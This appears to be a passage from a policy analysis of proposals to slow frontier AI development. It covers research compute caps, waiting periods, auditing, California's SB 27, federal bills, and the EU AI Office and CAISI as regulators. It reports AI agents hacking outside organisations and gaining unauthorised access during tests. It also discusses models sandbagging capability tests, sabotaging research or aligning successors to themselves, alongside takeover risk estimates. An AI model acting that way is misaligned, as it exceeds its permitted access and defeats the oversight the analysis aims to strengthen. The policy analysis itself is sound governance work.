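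Some customers also have agreements under which the AI company keeps no copy of what they send or receive. The log would still show the account, the model and the amount of text. An auditor could see that an account used an enormous amount of compute, but not whether the customer was drafting contracts or running machine-learning experiments. This uncertainty would matter more after a cap, because customers would use about half of the compute in Dean and Larsen's example. Reading everything customers send and receive would settle the question, but it would break the company's promises to them.

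Dean and Larsen argue that, with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to mislead them. This figure is closer to a design target than to a measured error rate, because it rests on their own analysis of possible attacks and countermeasures for an audit system that companies have yet to build.

The tighter the cap, the more accurate the audit has to be. If the 6% error means 6 percentage points of total compute, a company that reports using 15% for research might really be using 21%, which is 40% more than a 15% cap allows. Under a 5% cap, the same error could hide use of more than twice the limit. A regulator who wanted to be sure that nobody exceeded 15% would have to set the reported limit at 9%, which would hold honest companies to 9% as well. For a hostile state, an accurate audit would also require monitoring the hardware itself.

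### How much time a cap might buy

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a burst of progress from recursive self-improvement, by about a year. They think this is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to adopt a more durable policy. Lifland used the same group's modelling to estimate the effects of waiting periods and of Anthropic's delay to pretraining.

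| Measure | Assumptions | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on capability research | Starts in January 2027 | About a year to the intelligence explosion |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Applies throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same two milestones |
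| Six-week delay to a pretraining run | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

All of these estimates come from one group's model and have wide uncertainty. Lifland's figures are medians, and he thinks the estimate for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. The rows also refer to different milestones, so they don't show that a 15% cap is exactly six times as effective as a 60-day wait. Lifland and colleagues start from median dates in 2027 for an AI that fully automates AI research, which is also contestable. Someone who doubts that AI will soon speed up its own development would expect a waiting period to have a smaller effect, because there would be less AI-driven research to delay.

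The ranking of the estimates is more plausible than their size. If only a training run is delayed, better methods accumulate, creating what Lifland calls a software overhang. Progress can then jump when the run starts, and competitors may steal the unused improvements before it does. A research cap reduces the experiments that produce those improvements.

Some independent work supports the idea that research compute strongly affects the pace of AI development. METR attributed about 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. Allowing for this extra compute brings AI's share below 50%. Tadepalli infers the extra compute from this incentive, so disclosing how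 much compute Anthropic's researchers actually received would be a good test of the argument.

Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In Dean and Larsen's example, the capability total falls from 66% to 20% of compute, a cut of about 70%. If labour stayed the same, progress would slow by only 42%, to 0.30^0.45, or about 58%, of its former speed. The slowdown would be larger where AI agents supply the labour, because the chips that run them also count towards the cap. If agents did all the research and their numbers fell in proportion, progress would slow by the full 70%.

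Companies would also regain some of the lost speed as they grew, because a cap on the share of compute used for capability research lets the amount rise with the total. A company that cut this share from 66% to 15% would return to its original amount of research compute once its total compute had grown 4.4-fold. Companies would have good reason to spend their allowance on the most productive work. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that training models to reason often improves capability more, per unit of compute, than other methods applied after pretraining. Regulators would therefore need to measure capabilities as well, and lower the cap if progress remained too fast.

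The benefit also depends on where the freed compute goes. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who can reduce service to customers only by a limited amount and delay each capability only until a deadline. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduced the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% when the initial risk was lower. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point.

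This challenges a proposal that gives most of the freed compute to customers. The deadlines in Gan's model rule out long delays, so the model cannot show that a long delay would be useless. But it suggests that a minimum for safety research deserves as much attention as a maximum for capability research. Gan also finds that fixing the safety share before anyone knows how well safety research will work has little downside, unless that research also advances capability. Auditors would then face the same mixed projects that make a research cap hard to enforce.

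### Caps, waiting periods and judgements of risk

To enforce a cap, an auditor has to decide what each computing job was for and how much compute it used. Total compute matters less for a waiting period, but the auditor must establish when the company last trained a model, whether the model is new enough to be restricted, and whether each use of it counts as AI research. The auditor still needs a full account of the company's chips and has to watch for research that customers pass back to the company.

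*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, by two members of the AI Futures Project (elifland and romeo, 2026), distinguishes several versions of a rule limiting which models a company's researchers may use. The rule could restrict them to models of at least a certain age, models no more capable than those the company had some months earlier, or models below a fixed level of capability. An age limit requires only a date, while the other versions require a reliable capability test. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch a model trained to underperform on such a test by giving it extra training on the relevant tasks and having AI systems review the company's research.

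Waiting periods have some advantages over caps. The public would probably get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it, giving society more time to react. AI systems inside the company would also take longer to become capable of sabotaging research or aligning the next model to themselves. elifland and romeo nevertheless rate caps as about equally good or slightly better. Ideally, they would use both, since each mainly takes effect at a different stage. They think the choice is close enough that political feasibility should decide it.

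A limit based on judged risk is much harder to audit. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticises a version in which a company must convince outside auditors that its model will not cause harm or escape human control. If they are unconvinced, the company must halt development until it addresses their concerns. Westover objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover expects regulatory capture, in which companies continue dangerous work with official approval.

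Westover also thinks that such a system could act too late because it would intervene only when danger is close. Even if a company never deploys a dangerous model, it might discover methods that someone else steals and misuses. A cap would also slow the discovery of those methods.

Setting the limit would be difficult even with competent assessors. For example, the AI Futures Project supposes that the United States, acting alone, could reduce the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40% while staying ahead of China. That 40% corresponds to a risk of roughly 1% per month from each of three leading companies over 17 months. US aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. Assessors would have to tell a monthly risk of 1% from one of 2% without any past AI takeovers to learn from.

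There is still a serious case for judging risk directly. A research cap treats a careful company and a reckless one the same if both spend 15%, and gives neither a reason to choose safer designs. The AI Futures Project argues that under a risk limit, companies could benefit from agreeing to use algorithms that were safer but ten times less efficient. If a company caught a model trying to align its successor to itself, the assessors could press the company to withdraw the model until it had a good remedy, which would be much better than slowing all research by the same amount.

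Slowing down could also mean losing some of the gains in economic growth and medicine that IFP considers possible. IFP would encourage companies to reallocate resources only after automated AI research passed a threshold for severe risk. Amodei favours blocking the training or deployment of models whose safety and security have not kept up with their capabilities. If AI turns out to be less dangerous than feared, rules of this kind would do much less harm than a permanent cap.

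They would also give governments more discretion. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland thinks contested judgements are unavoidable given the present science. He would still let the government block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work. The AI Futures Project would average the estimates of several assessors and give each assessor the same weight for every company, which would make it harder to single out a company.

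A cap is less open to political abuse because one percentage applies to every company, and a bribed official would have to overlook a figure that other people could check. Officials could still show some favouritism in how they classify projects. In the example of the error-finding model, an official could report 20% for a friendly company and 23% for a disfavoured one with the same projects. Published classification rules and a right of appeal would reduce that risk, but companies could use appeals to delay a decision while the research continued.

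## Bills in California and Congress that would limit the pace

On December 7, 2026, California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would legally bind the largest AI developers to a research compute cap and a waiting period. The bill is only a proposal, and the legislature starts work in earnest on January 4, 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. California's existing frontier AI law, SB 53, requires disclosure but lets companies set their own pace.

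### What the law requires now

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The act addresses catastrophic risk, which a California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. None of the act's requirements limits how fast a company can develop AI.

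SB 53 gives some legal force to companies' own promises. A large developer that breaks its published framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If Anthropic wrote its 14-day waiting period into its framework, ignoring the period would be a violation. But the company could drop the period if it published the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes their laws and California's as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, none of which limits the pace of development.

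AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would strengthen SB 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it on the same day as SB 27. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, describes it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and actual enforcement, and notes that it would add recursive self-improvement to the list of catastrophic risks. The state would assign the evaluators. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* reported that the California Office of Emergency Services (OES) could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. A third bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) described a package from the same day that included a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

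### What SB 27 would restrict

SB 27's limits apply to a "very large frontier developer". Lifland and colleagues describe this as a company that has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and, in the past 12 months, has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development, including staff pay. They support the bill despite their criticisms of it, and they have advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), Senator Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but he did not name them.

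From April 1, 2027, each of these companies could use no more than a set percentage of its compute for frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The waiting period would take effect on the same date. For a set time after last changing a model's weights, a company could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve how it designs and trains frontier models. During that time, it could still train the model further, evaluate it, serve it to customers, or use it for safety and security.

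The waiting period starts when the weights last changed, so every update restarts it. Suppose the period is 60 days, and a company finishes a model on May 1 and updates it on June 1. Researchers could use the May version from June 30 but would have to wait until July 31 for the updated one. This is stricter than Anthropic's voluntary rule, under which the company decides which models advance the frontier enough for the rule to apply.

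The bill leaves blank both the percentage and the length of the wait, which largely determine how much it would slow anyone down. A 60% cap, for example, would barely affect a company that already spends 64% of its compute on research.

From July 2027, the OES could also limit the rate of AI progress in other ways or require companies to spend a minimum share of compute on safety. Mowshowitz reads these powers as including absolute limits on capability. Focal News reported that the office would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter, so it could tighten them if progress remained too fast. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* adds that the office would first have to make regulatory findings and review less burdensome options. That requirement would make arbitrary orders harder to defend, but companies could also challenge the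 findings in court, so the office would need staff who could write findings that would hold up.

### How the state would find a violation

Each company would have to publish a monthly "frontier visibility report" covering its models' capabilities, how it divides its compute, and surveys of how much AI speeds up its employees' work. Independent evaluators would verify the reports, but Lifland and colleagues note that the bill requires verification only from October 1, 2028, 18 months after the cap begins. Until then, the regulator would have no power to audit the companies itself.

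For those 18 months, the OES would adjust a legal limit every quarter using figures that the regulated companies had measured themselves. The companies could also choose how to measure their compute. Outsiders could still learn of a violation if an employee reported it or if the required surveys revealed an inconsistency, for instance if staff reported that AI agents were doing most of their experiments while the company declared very little compute for research. The evaluators already working inside Anthropic and OpenAI might also notice a violation, but those companies set the terms of the evaluators' access.

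AB 1 might close part of this gap, because its state-assigned evaluators would not depend on a company's invitation. The legislature could also move SB 27's verification date forward. Finding enough qualified people would be harder. Focal News reported that the cost of independent evaluation was still undecided. California has passed two other laws on AI auditors, but Moses notes that neither requires an AI company to be audited. One creates a voluntary system of government-approved auditors, and the other requires AI auditors to register starting in 2029, after SB 27's verification duty would begin.

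Much of the research that matters might not break the rules, because the cap and the waiting period cover only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. That threshold is modest for a leading company, since 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could reach it in about a month at typical efficiency. A company could train a new model just below the threshold and use it for research immediately.

Better training methods make this exemption more useful to companies each year. Suppose developers need only a third as much compute each year to reach the same capability. They could then match a 2026 model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP with a 2027 model that took 10^25, which is the threshold. Lifland and colleagues think a new model below the threshold could probably already outperform the older, larger models allowed after a wait of several months. They recommend removing or revising the exemption, and doubt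 that the waiting period would do much to slow rapid self-improvement if the exemption stays.

The same threshold affects which companies the bill covers, because only research on models above 10^25 FLOP counts towards the $1 billion. A company that spent $5 billion on research could escape both limits if it spent no more than $1 billion of that on models above the threshold.

Developers could also get around the limits by outsourcing research. A company may sell a new model to customers during the waiting period, and a startup that buys access may use it for AI research without waiting. This work would not count towards the developer's cap either. The startup could then sell the results to the developer while the developer's own staff were still waiting to use the model for research.

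### Who could sue, and what a violation would cost

Only the state's attorney general could enforce SB 27. Competitors that fell behind a company violating the bill could not sue, and neither could members of the public. The attorney general could ask a court to order an end to the violation and impose fines, but the bill contains no criminal penalties.

The current attorney general, Rob Bonta, is a sponsor of SB 27. In November 2026 his office sued OpenAI, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. The attack took place in July, so even a motivated office needed about four months to file a case over a well-publicised incident, and a court still has to decide it. Investigators would have much less to start from if a company secretly breached a compute cap. A successor with other priorities might also choose not to sue, and nobody else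 could bring the case instead.

The maximum fine per violation per day would be $1 million or a percentage of the company's global annual revenue, whichever is greater. The bill leaves this percentage blank too. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing reported by Fortune, or $68 billion a year at that rate. A fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, about 0.5% of that revenue. If the percentage were 1%, the maximum would be $680 million per violation per day.

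Under the deterrence condition, a penalty must exceed $55 billion to deter a breach worth $10 billion to a company if the chance of detection is 90% and the chance that the authority then acts is 20%. The table shows how long a single violation by a company with Anthropic's revenue would have to continue before the maximum fines reached that amount.

| Percentage of annual revenue per day | Maximum fine per day | Maximum fine per year | Time to reach $55 billion |
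|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the $1 million minimum applies | $1 million | $365 million | About 150 years |
| 0.01% | $6.8 million | $2.5 billion | About 22 years |
| 0.1% | $68 million | $25 billion | About 2.2 years |
| 1% | $680 million | $248 billion | 81 days |

If the fine were only $1 million a day, a company could treat it as a cost of doing research. A company that broke the cap from the first day until verification began would owe at most $549 million for that violation, even if the state was certain to catch and punish it. With the 1% daily penalty, a three-month breach could cost more than the advantage was worth. The assumed 90% chance of detection is also far too high for the period before October 2028. If the chance were 30%, the required penalty would rise to about $167 billion, which would take about eight months to accumulate at 1% a day.

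These are maximum fines, and a court could impose much less. The US Constitution forbids excessive fines, so a penalty of several times a company's annual revenue would face a serious challenge. But a company that broke several rules would face a separate fine for each.

A penalty set as a percentage of revenue also works poorly against a developer with a lot of investors' money and few customers. At 1%, a new lab with revenue of $1 billion a year would owe at most $10 million a day, though it might gain as much from a breach as Anthropic would. A penalty based on research spending would suit such a lab better.

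A court order might deter more than the fine. A company that ignored it would be in contempt of court, and a judge could keep increasing the penalties until the company obeyed. An order that stopped unlawful research within weeks would also remove most of the gain from cheating. But the attorney general would need evidence to persuade a judge to act that quickly, and SB 27 delays the main source of that evidence until October 2028.

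### Whether the limits could start in time

A California law normally takes effect the January after it passes. Moses explains that a bill ordinarily needs an urgency clause and a two-thirds vote to take effect sooner. SB 27 therefore has less than three months between the start of the session and its April 1 start date to win 27 of 40 votes in the state Senate and 54 of 80 in the Assembly. If it passed in 2027 by a simple majority, the cap would ordinarily not take effect until January 2028.

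That delay matters if the bill's supporters are right about how fast AI is advancing. One AI Futures Project forecaster gives May 2027 as the median date for an AI that outperforms human AI researchers, and the SB 27 analysis's co-authors have medians later that year. By those forecasts, a cap starting in January 2028 would probably come too late. Anyone who expects slower progress has more reason to accept a later start in return for better definitions and working audits.

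The bill has more support than such a strict proposal would have had a year earlier. Mowshowitz endorsed it because of the urgency, though in 2025 his worries about poor implementation would have stopped him. He also relayed support from individual researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although one OpenAI employee had mixed feelings about capping a fraction of compute. White reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Governor-elect Xavier Becerra to make the bill a priority. As governor, Becerra could veto the bill even if both chambers passed it. Newsom did this in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models promptly.

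### Proposals in Congress

A federal law could bind companies in every state, and Amodei has outlined five principles that one might contain. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits that rule out full recursive self-improvement, and would govern the overall pace of frontier development. The first three principles would mainly let a regulator see what companies were doing, while the other two would restrict what they could do. AB 1 and SB 27 together address many of the same matters. Amodei called his text an early outline, and it has no legal standing.

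The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on September 23, 2026, goes much further. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), it would permanently prohibit any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. The department would have Cabinet rank, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

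Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. A prison sentence deters differently from a fine because it falls on individuals. Shareholders would receive most of the gain from an illegal training run, while the executive who ordered it could go to prison. Engineers would also have a strong personal reason to refuse to work on it. But prosecutors would have to prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt. A defendant could dispute what it means for a system to exceed "human cognitive ability", since models already surpass people at some tasks and fail at others. The heavier penalty could therefore be harder to impose.

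The Sanders bill also differs from SB 27 in what happens if the regulator isn't ready. Setting up a federal agency takes time. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, opened a year after Congress created it in 2010. Under the Sanders bill, advanced development would stay paused during such a delay, so companies would want the department to start work quickly. Under SB 27, companies could keep reporting unverified figures until verification began. Pausing first makes enforcement simpler, but government delays would then harm the companies and everyone who would have benefited from their work.

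Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress and noted that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) reported that the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, and that Casar had named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. That Congress begins on January 3, 2027, and bills not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs.

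The same deadline applies to the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed in July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors' summary lists independent audits, incident reporting and risk assessments, under national standards meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Those duties could help a regulator detect violations of a pace limit, but the summary does not list such a limit.

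A separate federal draft bill could stop California from enforcing its own limits. For three years after taking effect, the Great American AI Act would override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) described the draft in June, and Newsweek reported in December that nobody had formally introduced it. If Congress enacted the provision in mid-2027, SB 27's limits could be unenforceable until mid-2030. Uniform rules would spare companies from conflicting state requirements, and they would suit a national problem better if they included a federal pace limit. Without a federal limit, the override would remove the only binding limit that any government in the United States had adopted.

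Even without a new federal law, SB 27 would probably face a legal challenge. Moses notes that a US Justice Department task force is already targeting California's AI laws.

### Whether a domestic limit would help China

The most common argument against a limit on American companies is that China would overtake them. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Senator Becker replies that the United States will not win a race by creating "a system we can neither understand nor control".

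The objection depends on how the delay compares with the American lead. If a limit delays a given capability by less than the lead, American companies still get there first. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which the group expects to delay full automation of AI research by about two months, would use up a sixth of that lead. A 15% cap, with a delay of about a year, could use up nearly all of it. If the lead is only six months, the waiting period would leave the United States about four months ahead, and the cap would put it about six months behind.

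This comparison is rough, and it may overstate how much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down. Chinese companies learn from American models and published methods, so a slower American frontier would probably slow them too. The year is also an estimate of how long China would take to reach today's frontier, and companies with fewer chips could take longer to automate AI research. But a secret Chinese breakthrough or the theft of an American model could shorten the lead without warning.

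Whether the US should give up some of its lead over China to slow down also depends on how much doing so would reduce the risk of an AI takeover. If careful American pacing could cut that risk from 75% to about 40%, as the AI Futures Project supposes, giving up most of the lead is justified. For someone who puts the risk at 2%, even halving it would gain only one percentage point, which might not justify a much greater chance that China develops advanced AI first. This disagreement comes more from the wide differences in estimates of takeover risk than from differences in estimates of the US lead.

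SB 27's quarterly reviews partly address this concern, because the OES could loosen the limits if China began to catch up. But the OES is a state emergency office with no foreign intelligence service, and the companies asking it to loosen the limits would also be among its best sources on Chinese progress.

A related worry is that companies would move the work elsewhere. Moving a data centre would not help a company if the cap counted its compute everywhere. The company would have to take its research out of California's legal reach, perhaps by moving its headquarters and many of its staff, and moving to another state would be easier than moving abroad. The extent of California's reach is also uncertain. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, which covers pigs raised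 in other states. But that law governs sales inside California, while SB 27 would restrict internal research that a company might carry out in Texas and never sell to anyone. A federal limit would remove the incentive to move to another state, but not the incentive to move abroad.

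## The regulators that exist: the EU AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

SB 27 would put a state emergency office in charge of a pace limit, but two public bodies already specialise in frontier AI. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the European Union's AI Act. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models for dangerous abilities. Neither could run a pace limit today. The AI Office is small, and its strong legal powers concern the sale of models more than the research behind them, while CAISI cannot order a company to do anything.

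### What the AI Office can order

The AI Act regulates risk but does not limit the pace of development. A company may train more capable models as often as it likes if it meets its duties for each one. Makers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. Makers of the most advanced models must also address dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

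These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model and order the company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict access to the European market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Omnibus, a later amendment, postponed the rules for certain high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but the Commission began enforcing the rules on general-purpose models on schedule.

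A European Commission regulation, the *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), sets out how the evaluations work. The Commission can demand a model's weights and source code, the systems that run it, and every level of access the company's employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators are doing. METR and Apollo have had to negotiate for much less. If serious harm threatens, the Commission can keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding, before opening formal proceedings. A company facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's findings.

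The fine would be too small to enforce a pace limit. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate of $68 billion a year, a 3% fine would be about $2 billion, so a company certain to be fined would still gain from a breach worth $10 billion. Removing a product from the market could cost a company more. After the summer's hacking incidents, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But a company that lost the right to sell a model in Europe could still use it in California to build the next one.

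It is also unclear how much of a company's research the act covers. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, and lawyers cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) argue that the exemption covers such testing. The Commission can argue otherwise, because the act also tells makers of systemic-risk models to reduce risks that stem from a model's "development". If the lawyers are right, the AI Office would need a new law before it could enforce a research compute cap or a waiting period. Even if the Commission is right, it could demand safer research but would still have no rule limiting the pace of that research.

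### The Office's first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing. According to Constantin, Euronews reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after their agents hacked into outside organisations. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three of them. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient. It asked about outside evaluation, the monitoring of how customers use models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

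The actions reported so far are all requests for information. In mid-October the Office was still gathering facts about the July attack. That is quick for a European investigation, especially since the Office's powers began only in August, but it would be slow for enforcing a pace limit, because a company that ignored a 60-day waiting period in July could have finished the forbidden research by the end of September.

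Staffing is part of the difficulty. The Office has more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit at 36. The Office started in 2024 with a budget of about €46.5 million. A panel of 60 independent scientists, whose appointment the Commission announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), helps the Office. According to the Commission, the panel held a special meeting on October 9 about loss of control and recursive self-improvement. It can advise on hard cases, but its members have other jobs and cannot read a company's compute logs every fortnight.

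### CAISI's position in Washington

The Biden administration set up CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), without a statute of its own. The Trump administration has renamed it twice, most recently as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most proposals for it still call it CAISI. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The bill faces the same January 3 deadline as the FRONTIER Act.

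Companies voluntarily share models with CAISI before release. CAISI cannot compel access, block a release or impose a fine. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its entire budget would cover about 25 people at Anthropic's entry-level pay of around $400,000.

CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director has run the centre since then (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why.

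CAISI still does useful technical work. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions and the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. The benchmark came 20 months after the partnership was announced in February 2025. A regulator of the pace of AI development would have to develop measurements far more quickly, and for things that are harder to measure, such as how much AI speeds up AI research.

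### A mandatory test with a deadline

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a bigger role for CAISI. Once the centre had enough expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the company could release the model without penalty.

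Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out a weakness in this design, which is that the rule constrains companies only as far as CAISI can keep up with them. Suppose the deadline is 30 days, a thorough evaluation takes one team 30 days, and CAISI has three teams. If five companies submit models in the same week, two of the models would legally reach the public without a finished test. Companies would also learn which weeks were busy and could time their submissions accordingly.

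Khan suggests either guaranteeing enough funding for the evaluations or replacing automatic permission with a limited extension. But an agency that disliked a company could use an extension to stall. OpenAI's version protects companies from that, and Khan accepts that avoiding a single government censor has value. However, the only remaining safeguards are publicity before the release and liability after it, and neither can undo a catastrophe. A better compromise might be one extension of fixed length, after which CAISI would have to persuade a judge to delay the release further.

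Anthropic's framework, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that fail their tests. That would give CAISI authority over products but not over the pace of development, because a developer could already have used the model for research.

Khan's other objections apply to almost any pace limit. No agreed method exists for measuring recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI's proposal would have CAISI develop one with the companies it would be measuring. Definitions also take time. Four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, officials had not settled which incidents companies must report. Khan also questions the plan to certify private auditors, because with only about five leading developers, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps sooner and with more independence from the companies.

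### What a pace regulator would need

A regulator that had to find a breach and stop it within weeks would need at least six things:

- It needs technical staff at competitive pay. Khan notes that special hiring rules can bring people in faster but do not close the pay gap with industry.
- It needs secure access to models, compute logs and employees. If it copied the weights of every leading model to its own machines, it would become a more attractive target for thieves than any one company, so it should do most of its work on the companies' premises.
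- It needs its own compute. Running tests is cheap compared with training, but retraining a model to reveal hidden abilities takes chips that the company cannot watch. The regulator would also use AI systems to sort millions of computing jobs, and should not depend on Anthropic's models alone to audit Anthropic.
- It needs authority to act within days. The AI Office can do this for sales in an emergency, but nobody in Brussels or Washington has a specific power to halt a training run for exceeding a pace limit.
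- It needs an appeal process. The order should normally stay in force during the appeal, so that appealing does not buy time. A judge would then have to rule within weeks, because a mistaken halt could cost a company its lead.
- It needs protection from capture by the companies and from misuse by politicians.

Capture is hard to avoid because the best-qualified people have worked at the companies or hope to. Khan recommends cooling-off periods and rules that keep officials away from cases involving a former employer. Under the European regulation, the Commission must consider whether an outside expert had a contract with any AI provider in the previous 12 months. METR's and Apollo's agreements with OpenAI do not automatically bar them, but each expert who works inside a company leaves regulators with one fewer they can present as clearly independent.

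IFP recommends giving CAISI at least $84 million a year and 184 staff, or about $457,000 per employee for all expenses. It thinks managing a response to automated AI research would take substantially more. Under its plan, CAISI would place staff inside AI companies, organise outside evaluators and advise on export controls. IFP wants the Commerce Department to lead on frontier AI and intelligence agencies to warn of foreign advances. CAISI would write guidelines in advance for IFP's preferred risk thresholds and for how companies could move resources out of automated research without going out of business.

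Most of IFP's proposals would make the government more likely to notice a problem. They would do less to make anyone act on it, because IFP proposes guidelines without asking for the power to punish companies that ignore them. IFP would also let CAISI sign contracts with companies, for instance to subsidise computing for their alignment teams. That could speed up safety research, but an agency that pays for a company's safety team has some reason to report that the team is succeeding.

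IFP also wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior White House or Cabinet-level official. Something similar may already be happening informally. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI's staff to report to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think the connection could bring the centre more money and influence. Both are plausible. A regulator needs access to the president's advisers to get a quick decision, but a president who can rewrite its findings could spare a friendly company or halt a disfavoured one. Congress could reduce that danger by giving the director a fixed term and requiring the agency to publish its findings before the White House can edit them.

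### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

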